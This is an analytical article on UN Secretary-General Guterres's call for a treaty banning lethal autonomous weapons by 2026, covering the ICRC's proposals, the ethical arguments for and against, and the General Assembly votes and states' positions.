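# Guterres's call to ban lethal autonomous weapons by 2026

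## What did Guterres ask for, and when?

António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations since January 2017, has argued since 2018 that international law should ban machines that can kill people without human control. In July 2023 he asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the others. Campaigners call the weapons "killer robots", a phrase Guterres has adopted, and diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapon systems". His deadline and his term both expire at the end of 2026.

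A lethal autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a legal definition, but this one is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to strengthen international humanitarian law. This law of armed conflict requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. In a March 2026 position paper, the ICRC (2026) said these weapons differ from others because their users cannot determine in advance who or what the weapons will strike, or exactly when or where.

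The mechanism can be crude and does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes weapons whose sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and which strike when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. Landmines fit the definition, as do the guns that ships use against incoming missiles and certain loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find something to attack. A drone that steers itself but waits for a person to choose the target does not fit, nor does software that only advises an officer on targets. Apart from mines, armed forces today mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, while an operator watches and can intervene. The ICRC expects these limits to weaken as militaries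 add AI, swarms and new types of target.

A Secretary-General can propose a treaty, bring governments together to discuss it and report on their views, but he cannot make law. Guterres acknowledged in 2023 that member states had "the primary responsibility" for the changes he wanted. Persuasion from his office can still help. In *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots recalled that Boutros Boutros-Ghali endorsed a ban on anti-personnel landmines early on, and that his successor Kofi Annan took part in the negotiations and the signing ceremony of the 1997 treaty.

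Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in the UN General Assembly and under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). All 193 UN member states have a vote in the General Assembly, and a majority there can start disarmament talks. The CCW, a UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, has 128 parties, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Its meetings decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. Its members have considered rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, according to UN News (2025), and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

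### From an offer of help to a deadline

On 24 May 2018, Guterres launched the United Nations' *An Agenda for Disarmament* in Geneva. In it he offered to help states work out new "political or legally binding arrangements" to keep humans in control of the use of force, but he did not yet ask for a ban. He noted that a growing number of states wanted one and that others thought existing humanitarian law sufficient, and he advised restraint in acquiring weapons of doubtful legality. Stop Killer Robots counted 26 states in favour of a ban treaty that summer. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had just rejected any move to negotiate new law.

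Four months later, in his *Address to the General Assembly* (2018) on 25 September, Guterres used harsher language but still made no demand. He called the prospect of machines "with the discretion and power to take human life" morally repugnant and warned of new arms races. He did not mention a prohibition or a treaty, and said he was encouraged by ten possible guiding principles that the GGE had drawn up the month before.

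Guterres called for the ban at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 5 November 2018. In *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*, he said such machines "should be banned by international law". He then told the audience that treaties are a poor tool for most technology because "everything is already very different" by the time governments have discussed, approved and ratified a convention and put it into effect. For most digital technology, he preferred forums where governments, companies and academics could agree on protocols and codes of conduct.

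The two positions are compatible, since he allowed that some areas need international law and evidently put these weapons among them. But his complaint about speed applies equally to weapons. The CCW discussions were already four years old, and he did not explain in Lisbon how a weapons treaty would avoid this problem.

In March 2019, Guterres sent the GGE a message, *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*. He repeated that international law should prohibit the machines, but did not say whether this required a new law. He noted that some delegates thought new law was necessary, while others argued for "political measures and guidelines". He told them to narrow their differences and said he was confident they could do so in a framework such as the CCW. It is slightly odd to call for a legal prohibition while leaving guidelines open as an option, because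 guidelines are not binding. Most likely, he was stating his own view of the weapons and leaving the choice of instrument to states. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Urges Action on 'Killer Robots' as Geneva Talks Open* reports that he asked for new rules again in December 2021.

In July 2023, Guterres recommended that governments conclude, by 2026, a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, meaning a treaty or a protocol to an existing treaty. He made the recommendation in the United Nations' *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), a policy brief he submitted to governments as they prepared for a UN summit in 2024. In *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, Stop Killer Robots welcomed an "unprecedented timeline" and said about 90 states already favoured a legal instrument.

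Guterres repeated the deadline three months later in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, which UN News (2023) reported in October. In the *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they asked leaders to launch negotiations and finish them by 2026. He repeated the date in a 2024 report to the General Assembly and again in May 2025, in a message to consultations in New York that the UN published as *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System 'Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned'*.

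### What changed in 2026

In 2026, the deadline year, Guterres stopped naming a date for the finished treaty. That July he opened a UN meeting on the governance of civilian AI. His remarks, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, also covered weapons because "the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield". He called lethal autonomous weapons killer robots and said that international law must ban them, but he set no deadline.

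Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026), six days before the GGE met in Geneva. "Negotiations must begin now," they wrote, describing the CCW's Review Conference in November as the clearest path available. The parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years to review the treaty and set its future work.

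That conference opened on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres asked delegates to "move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*). The talks ended on 21 November without deciding whether the eventual instrument would be legally binding. Three days later, at the Security Council, Guterres again called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument (Deeb, 2026, *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*).

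In 2023 Guterres wanted a treaty finished by 2026, in August 2026 he wanted talks to begin, and in November he wanted states to move towards talks. I think this is better understood as adapting the request to the meeting than as a retreat, because a one-week conference can grant a mandate to negotiate but cannot produce a treaty. He never dropped his demand that the result be legally binding.

His description of the machines he wanted banned also changed. In Lisbon he spoke of machines with the power and discretion to take lives. In 2019 and 2023 he added "without human involvement". By May 2025 the phrase was "without human control", and in July 2026 it was "without human control and judgment". Taken literally, "without human involvement" covers almost nothing, because a person always switches the weapon on. The ICRC makes the same point when it insists that the decision to launch is always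 a human one. "Without human control and judgment" could cover far more, depending on how much of each a treaty requires, which states dispute.

### What the 2023 recommendation would ban

News coverage often shortens Guterres's position to a ban on autonomous weapons. For instance, CUAS Hub's *UN leader calls for ban on lethal autonomous weapons* described his May 2025 message as a call for a "global ban". Guterres has encouraged this with his wording in *A New Agenda for Peace*. Its passage on these weapons is headed "Prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", and just before the recommendation he wrote, without adding further conditions, that international law should prohibit machines that take lives without human involvement.

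The recommendation is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems "that function without human control or oversight", and the United Nations text adds "and which cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law". The treaty would also "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems". Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that the August 2026 appeal, which has the same structure, "stops short of calling for a blanket ban".

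Which weapons fall into the prohibited tier depends on what "and" means. If it joins two separate tests, the treaty bans a weapon only if nobody controls or oversees it and it also has no lawful use. If the words after "and" simply describe the uncontrolled weapons, then Guterres believes such weapons can never comply with the law, and the lack of control or oversight is enough to ban them.

There is evidence for both. The comma, the switch from "that" to "which", and the preceding unconditional sentence suggest a description. The ordinary meaning of "and" suggests two tests, as does the 2024 report, in which Guterres dropped the comma and wrote "and that cannot be used in compliance", according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. On the wording alone, I lean towards two tests, but without much confidence.

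If there are two tests, the prohibition adds little to the law. Customary humanitarian law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so a ban limited to weapons with no lawful use would largely write down an existing rule. A specific treaty would still settle some of the disagreements among states about what the general rules require of autonomous weapons. But the ICRC points out that weapons treaties have often prohibited weapons that the general rules did not rule out in every case.

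The ICRC's own proposal avoids the problem, because it does not ask whether a lawful use exists. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, which in the ICRC's view is likely to include those that incorporate machine learning and certain swarms;
- weapons that their makers design, or their users employ, to target people directly.

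All other autonomous weapons would face strict limits. Users could aim them only at objects that are military by nature, such as warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The rules would also cap the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Where feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Otherwise, the weapon would need a way to destroy or neutralise itself.

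In their October 2023 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric asked for a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and they called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that "we must not cross". Guterres had thus endorsed two different tests for what a treaty should ban within three months, since the July text based its ban on control and lawfulness rather than predictability.

### Three hypothetical weapons

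Three invented weapons show how these versions differ. The first is a naval gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires on its own, while an officer watches and can stop it. The second is an army drone sent to find and destroy armoured vehicles inside a square 10 km on each side, for 30 minutes, with no radio link after launch. The third is a drone, also without a radio link, that hunts for people whose heat and movement match a stored profile of a fighter, and keeps going until its battery runs out.

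| Hypothetical weapon | Guterres, if "and" sets two tests | Guterres, if lack of control is enough | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun | Regulate | Regulate | Restrict |
| Drone seeking armoured vehicles | Regulate | Prohibit, unless limits set before launch count as control | Restrict if predictable, otherwise prohibit |
| Drone hunting people | Prohibit only if no lawful use exists | Prohibit | Prohibit |

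Every version of the proposed ban would let navies keep guns that shoot down missiles, subject to rules on their use. These guns are an easy case because a person oversees them and a missile is always a military target.

The vehicle drone is much harder to classify. An attack with it could well be lawful in a tank battle over an empty desert. If Guterres meant to ban only weapons that both lack human control and cannot comply with the law, the drone would not be banned, because it can comply. If lack of control is enough, the answer depends on what control means. Some would call it control that the commander chose the area, the time and the type of target. Others would say that control ended at launch, because nobody can call the drone back if a column of refugees enters the square in the twentieth minute.

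For the ICRC, whether the drone should be banned depends on its software. A drone with a simple, well-tested sensor might count as predictable and would then face only limits, including a rule against using it where civilians are present. A drone with a machine-learning system that recognises vehicles in ways its operators cannot explain would probably be banned.

The two-test reading gives its most awkward result with the third drone. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Its example is that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like a soldier shouldering a weapon. But a significant risk of breaking the law does not make lawful use impossible, so a government that wanted to keep the drone could describe a sealed-off battlefield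 with no civilians, claim that the drone could be used lawfully there, and argue that the treaty should only regulate it.

If this drone had a radio link and an operator who could abort its attacks, it would have human oversight and so would fall outside Guterres's prohibited tier, however one reads the "and" in his wording. The ICRC's proposal would still ban it because it selects human beings as targets by itself.

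## Why call these weapons "morally repugnant", and does the argument hold?

Guterres shares the ICRC's objection to machines that select human beings as targets, but he asserts it more often than he argues for it. He usually calls these weapons "politically unacceptable", which is a claim about what governments will tolerate, and "morally repugnant", which is a separate claim about right and wrong.

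Guterres offered some evidence for the political claim in March 2019, when he told the GGE that no government or army he knew of wanted fully autonomous weapons with the power to kill. This was probably an accurate report of declared policy. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, had likewise recorded in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that governments able to build such weapons said they had no plans to use them. But he gave such statements little weight, because armed forces had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and dropped their reservations once arming them offered an advantage.

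A government can also reject "fully" autonomous weapons, meaning machines that nobody commands, and still build one that picks its own targets after launch. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, for example, required "appropriate levels of human judgement" but let officials approve autonomous weapons through special procedures. By June 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* described the weapons as "already a reality". Guterres's remark shows that few governments wanted to defend the idea in public, but it is poor evidence that they would give the weapons up. Five military powers had rejected negotiations on new law months before he made it.

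Guterres combines four arguments for the moral claim. He has called the machine targeting of humans a moral line, said that accountability cannot pass to machines, tied his ban to humanitarian law, and warned of arms races. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2019) separates claims about what the machines can do, claims about what they should do, and predictions about war and peace. The distinction matters because better technology can address only the first kind.

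| Argument | Central premise | What it would justify | Effect of better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | A person must judge that another person may be killed | A total ban on autonomous weapons that target people | None |
| Accountability | Someone must answer for each death | Regulation, and a ban on weapons nobody can predict | May strengthen it, if abler machines are less predictable |
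| Law | Lawful attacks need judgement in context | Regulation, and a ban where a weapon cannot comply | Weakens it |
| Security | Rivals will race to deploy, and fighting will escalate faster | Limits on all types, if rivals join | Strengthens it, as the military advantage grows |

### Dignity

Heyns argued that even if autonomous weapons obeyed humanitarian law and saved lives on average, it might still be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. If it is, he argued, nothing else could justify using these weapons. He thought that a human must make the decision and feel the loss of each life. He also valued the compassion that soldiers sometimes show beyond what the law requires, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would lack.

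In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro turned this into a duty by comparing killing in war with a trial. A defendant is entitled to have people weigh the evidence and consider whether the rule fits the case, and an automated judge would violate that right even if it made fewer mistakes. Asaro holds that every use of lethal force likewise needs an informed human decision. Having a person press the button is not enough, because in his view someone poorly trained who must approve targets too quickly to think about them is no better than an automaton.

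The argument has three steps:

1. It is wrong to kill people deliberately unless a person has judged that they may be killed.
2. A weapon that strikes whoever matches a sensor profile makes no such judgement. Its user cannot have made it either, because the user does not know who will match.
3. So it is wrong to kill people with such a weapon, however accurate it is.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against the weapons, makes the same complaint when it objects to algorithms that "reduce people to data points".

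Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, doubts that these weapons are unique in violating human dignity. In a personal post on the ICRC's law blog, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Pop argues that if dignity lies in our capacity to make our own choices, every weapon that kills us violates it, including missiles. If dignity means that humans rank above other things, death from a virus would violate it too. Sharkey supports a ban but agrees that other weapons compromise dignity, and she advises campaigners not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

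The comparison with landmines barely weakens the argument, since many states have banned landmines too, and Heyns counts the lack of human judgement among the reasons. Artillery is a harder case, because a crew shelling a trench does not know who is in it. If step 1 requires a judgement about each individual, the argument applies to artillery too. If a judgement about a group in a particular place is enough, artillery meets the requirement, but a commander who sends a drone after tanks in an empty stretch of desert may meet it too. The drone that hunts people until its battery runs out still fails, because nobody has made any judgement about the particular people it finds.

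Even this leaves the distinction between people and objects unclear, since an attack on a tank also kills its crew. The best defence of the distinction is that a tank is a military object whoever is inside it, while a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment and so cease to be a lawful target. But that is a practical argument about law and sensors more than about dignity.

Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tries instead to base the objection on the respect soldiers owe their enemies as human beings. That respect is missing if the robot itself does the killing. But he concedes that if the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, whether it shows disrespect depends largely on convention. He thinks this is still enough to support a prohibition, though he admits that the case for calling the weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed.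 *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow with the same title, calls the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

Sparrow's version of the argument gives Guterres's repetition a purpose. Conventions depend on what people widely regard as degrading, so by repeatedly calling these weapons repugnant, Guterres may help make their use an insult. This would not persuade someone who doesn't already find them repugnant.

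### Could the machines be more humane?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks opponents of the weapons overlook the civilians whom human soldiers kill. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge, fear, frustration and poor training, and 150 years of humanitarian law have not stopped them. He argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it could hold fire when unsure of a target. It could also combine more sensors than a person can, and it would not panic. Finally, it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin says contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.

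Arkin argues that there might be a moral duty to use robots if they obeyed the law better than soldiers, but he had tested only a prototype, in simulation. Writing later in *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) limited the weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, in wars between states and alongside soldiers. He supported a moratorium until research settled the matter, and said he would not oppose a ban if the weapons could not reduce civilian deaths.

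Asaro replies that the same technology could advise a human instead of replacing one. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes some of the fear that leads to mistakes. This is a good answer when there is time to take advice and a working radio link. It fails when an enemy jams the link or an attack arrives within seconds, which is when armed forces most want autonomy.

*Crimes of Dispassion* instead replies that the humane case is too abstract and idealised. It adds that these weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint weakens. Heyns raised a similar worry, that even if each war killed fewer people, more could die overall if governments went to war more readily.

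Recent wars have not settled the dispute. Alexander Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons cause casualties daily in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The ICRC said in June 2026 that the most technologically advanced conflicts had brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians. This is evidence against manufacturers' promises of cleaner wars, but much weaker evidence about Arkin's hypothesis, because those wars involve many kinds of weapon and many human decisions. A fair test would compare civilian deaths from autonomous and human-directed attacks on similar targets, and neither the ICRC nor Blanchard offers such a comparison.

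If Arkin turned out to be right, the dignity argument would still stand, but acting on it would mean more civilian deaths. Someone who rejects a weapon that spares civilians has to explain to those civilians why the way a decision to kill is made matters more than their survival. Heyns and Asaro accept that consequence, but many people would not, at least if the difference in deaths were large.

### Accountability

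In his 2019 message, Guterres quoted the GGE's 2018 principle that humans must keep responsibility for using weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Hardly anyone in this debate disagrees. Arkin, too, says that a human must always bear responsibility. So the principle alone does not favour a ban. A case for a ban also has to show that, for some weapons, no human could fairly be held responsible.

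Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human who did the same would face a war-crimes charge, but Sparrow argues that no one can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict what it will learn from experience. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the victims. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and that we owe this to our enemies and their families, so he concludes that using such an aircraft would be unethical.

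This "responsibility gap" covers only machines that make their own choices in some stronger sense than being unpredictable. Sparrow accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon resembles long-range artillery, and that the officer who takes the risk of using it remains responsible for it. He compares machines that do make their own choices with child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear the blame themselves.

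Critics say the commander remains responsible even then. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that he chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the comparison with child soldiers counts against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is clearly responsible for the killings they carried out, because people who give weapons to someone unfit to use them must answer for the results.

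Simpson and Müller do find a smaller responsibility gap. Nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge. Likewise, an autonomous weapon built to a proper standard could kill the wrong person in circumstances the standard didn't require it to handle, and nobody would be at fault. They conclude that governments must decide how reliable the weapons have to be, as they do for medicines. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check".

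These answers are stronger for moral responsibility than for criminal guilt. A volunteer who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does can hardly complain that blaming him is unfair, but his consent does not give him a guilty mind. Heyns points out that a commander is normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. A commander may know that autonomous weapons sometimes err without knowing that a particular one is about to bomb prisoners.

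Heyns suggested several remedies, all of them forms of regulation. States could assign responsibility before each use, record every lethal attack and review the footage, divide liability among several parties, or rewrite the rules on command. The argument supports a ban only for weapons so unpredictable that no commander could reasonably anticipate what they will do, which is close to one of the ICRC's two proposed prohibitions.

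### Law

The legal argument is that humanitarian law requires judgement in context, that the machines lack this judgement, and that a user cannot exercise it in advance without knowing what the weapon will strike. The proportionality rule, for instance, requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

The examples are persuasive. Sparrow notes that in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and that old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. Sharkey mentions children whom fighters have forced to carry rifles, and insurgents burying their dead. She also cites the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's distinction between an easy and a hard problem of proportionality. The easy problem is choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school, which software might do. The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies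 attacking near the school at all.

Some claims about what machines cannot do are out of date. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could weigh contradictory legal arguments and draw insight from them, which language models now do routinely. But a model in a data centre has an easier job than a drone's targeting software, which must work in seconds, on a small processor, against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Heyns also observes that the value of a target changes during a battle, and a drone out of radio contact cannot receive updates about those changes, however good its software is.

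Whether the argument holds therefore depends on the weapon and the setting. Heyns thought that a weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, while one that had to distinguish a civilian holding a piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Sparrow likewise accepts that autonomous weapons could lawfully attack certain targets in restricted settings. This supports strict limits on where and how forces use the weapons, but not a ban on all of them.

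Opponents of a treaty say existing law already bars weapons that cannot comply with it, and Arkin agrees that it does. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that joined the protocol to check whether each new weapon would break the law.

The reviews are weaker than they sound. Heyns describes them as internal exercises that rely on good faith, and states need not publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol, though it has reviewed its weapons since 1947. Testing is also difficult because nobody can rehearse every situation that might arise in a war.

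A better reason for new rules is that people interpret the existing ones differently. Asaro argues that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to decide on every use of lethal force, which would make autonomous weapons unlawful already. Arkin treats the same law as a standard of performance that a machine could meet, perhaps better than a soldier. Two armies could follow these readings in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. A treaty could settle the matter if it set specific limits, such as the ICRC's caps on area and duration, but one that required only "appropriate" human judgement would leave the same disagreement in place.

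### Security

On security, Sparrow argues that once one country can deploy weapons that work without human oversight, every other country has a powerful incentive to follow, because human operators slow a weapon down and enemies can attack the radio links that connect them to it. Wars might then start more easily because leaders would risk fewer of their own soldiers. They might also spread faster because machines would react to one another before anyone could intervene.

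Asaro gives the example of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones share index. Opposing weapons could set off a similar spiral that no government had chosen. The analogy is reasonable, but two armies at war have no common authority that could stop them the way a stock exchange can halt trading. Sharkey also cites work by Guglielmo Tamburrini, who fears that swarms could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could retaliate, which would tempt its rivals to strike first.

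These dangers do not depend on whether a weapon targets people. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that worries about peace and stability also apply to non-lethal systems. A swarm that destroyed only radars and missile launchers could still start a war, so a treaty that banned only the targeting of people would not address most of this problem.

The main objection to a ban is that nobody could check compliance. Heyns acknowledged that the technology develops in small steps and that the same robot can serve civilian or military purposes. He described Samsung guard robots that South Korea had placed on its border with the North. Human operators controlled them, but they also had an "automatic mode". An inspector looking at such a robot could not tell which mode its owner would use in a war. Arkin concluded that a ban seemed unenforceable, and recalled that Pope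 Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. A ban would also bind only the states that joined it, so cautious states might disarm while their rivals did not.

Supporters respond by citing the treaties on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Simpson and Müller think the landmine treaty undermines the claim that states must build a weapon because others will. Asaro argued in 2012 that the two bans had not eliminated the weapons but had made them less profitable to produce and more damaging to a military's reputation. The ICRC also cites a CCW protocol that prohibited blinding lasers before they were widely used.

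The record is more mixed than these examples imply. The bans changed what many armies and manufacturers did, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaty. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Armies may want autonomous weapons more than they wanted blinding lasers because, as Blanchard notes, autonomy lets weapons keep working without a radio link and could help make up for shortages of soldiers.

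The precedents also leave the verification problem unsolved. An inspector can count the mines in a warehouse, but checking a drone would mean examining its software and then trusting that nobody altered it afterwards. Rules on use may be easier to police than rules on possession. Recordings like those Heyns proposed could show whether a person had approved a target, if the attacking army agreed to hand them over.

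## How did governments respond in the General Assembly?

Since 2023 the General Assembly has adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons by very large majorities, but none set 2026 as the date for a treaty. In autumn 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a fourth text.

No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but a resolution does not oblige any state to give up a weapon. A majority can use one to express a view, order a report from the Secretary-General, arrange consultations, open treaty negotiations or approve a finished treaty. The Assembly approved the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers exports of conventional weapons, this way in 2013. Ten years later, Cuba still called that vote "premature", according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023).

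Members vote on each draft twice, in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly (the plenary). The same countries belong to both, but the totals differ because delegations miss votes.

### The four texts

The table gives votes in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Resolution | Main request | Committee vote | Plenary vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | A report by Guterres on governments' views | 164–5–8, November 2023 | 152–4–11, December 2023 |
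| 79/62 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13, November 2024 | 166–3–15, December 2024 |
| 80/57 | CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument | 156–5–8, November 2025 | 164–6–7, December 2025 |

Austria led the work on resolution 78/241. *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*, from the campaign group WILPF UK, called the committee vote "a huge win". South Africa voted for the draft as a whole but abstained on the paragraph requesting a report, citing the report's cost and the fact that CCW members had already made their views known. South Korea also voted in favour but warned that "an arbitrary deadline" would not help, presumably with Guterres's date in mind. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the resolution in the plenary.

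A year later, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed resolution 79/62. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists 15 states that abstained, including China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Ukraine and India, which had moved into this group. Klare writes in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the consultations were meant to advance slow-moving talks on a treaty or other agreement.

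In Resolution 80/57, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the General Assembly noted Guterres's calls "to commence negotiations" on a binding two-tier instrument but left out his deadline for finishing them. It also noted his remark that the CCW work was moving in the right direction. It then asked the CCW parties to work towards completing their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", which is weaker than asking them to negotiate.

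Governments were similarly cautious about substance. The resolution includes the phrase "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" but not "human control". Members reaffirmed the existing rule that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. They also accepted that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. They had ordered a report in 2023 and consultations in 2024, but this time they only put the subject on the next year's agenda and encouraged further exchanges.

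The 2026 committee text won 163 votes, seven more than the 2025 text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Support has been high and roughly flat since the first vote, so the changes in vote totals are weak evidence of a trend. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* contrasts the 166 yes votes in the 2024 plenary with 152 the year before. In committee, though, yes votes fell from 164 to 161 over the same period. The 2024 plenary total was higher than the committee total because five states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes only in the plenary.

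The United States probably voted against resolution 80/57, although it had voted for the first resolution and in 2024 neither opposed the second nor abstained. The United Nations library record for resolution 80/57 lists six votes against but does not name the states. On the day the committee approved that text, however, the United States joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a companion resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A government that rejected a call for discussion of military AI is unlikely to have voted for a text that looked forward to negotiations on autonomous weapons.

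### What Guterres's report found

In August 2024, the United Nations published the report the Assembly had ordered, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It included the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations, according to the Arms Control Association. Many states wrote jointly, so states and groups of states made only 58 submissions. Stop Killer Robots found that 47 of these supported some form of prohibition or regulation.

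That is 81% of the states that chose to respond, but well over half of the UN's members sent nothing. Support for "some form of prohibition or regulation" is also a much looser standard than support for a treaty. The campaign still listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opposed or undecided on a treaty.

The governments that replied agreed that international law applies in full to these weapons and that there is no common definition of them. Many wanted to preserve human control over the use of force, which they said includes knowing enough about the weapon and its surroundings, limiting its targets and where and how long it can operate, and being able to switch it off.

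They disagreed about nearly everything a treaty drafter would need to settle:

- Several thought negotiations could begin without an exact definition, or that one could emerge from the negotiations themselves. Others wanted a definition or general description to guide future work.
- Some considered the word "lethal" essential. Others said that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that non-lethal force can break the law too.
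- Several wanted to exclude automatic defences against aircraft and missiles, which armed forces have used for decades.
- At least one rejected "meaningful human control" as a useful focus and opposed any single standard for it.

Governments also divided over whether to keep the subject in the CCW or pursue a treaty elsewhere, for instance in the Assembly.

The Assembly had asked for the full range of views, and Guterres summarized them in deliberately neutral language. Phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed" make it hard to tell whether three governments held an opinion or thirty did. His own conclusions, in a separate section at the end, are far more forceful. He found a "strong sense that time is running out" and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. That deadline was his own recommendation and did not follow from anything the governments had agreed.

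Governments could have adopted Guterres's call at the UN summit in September 2024, for which he had written *A New Agenda for Peace*. In the summit's main document, the Pact for the Future, leaders promised to advance the discussions "with urgency" and to aim for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it could be a treaty or a political declaration. They set no date for completing it.

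The New York consultations followed on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) calls them the first Assembly meeting on autonomous weapons and reports that officials from 96 countries attended, along with UN agencies, the ICRC and campaign groups. The main benefit was including countries outside the CCW, which more than 60 UN members have not joined. Indonesia had given this as a reason for supporting the 2023 resolution. But the meeting was informal and had no power to negotiate, and fewer countries attended than belong to the CCW.

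### Governments that oppose a treaty or want to wait

Russia has the most categorical position. In 2023 its delegate opposed any binding instrument or moratorium and said international law did not need updating for these weapons. He argued that they can be more efficient than human operators, make fewer errors, and help with defence, counter-terrorism and mines. He also denied that humanity and public conscience could be the "absolute and sole condition" for restricting a weapon. Russia wants to keep the subject in the CCW and has an obvious reason to, because it can block a treaty there, but many governments that want rules also prefer the CCW.

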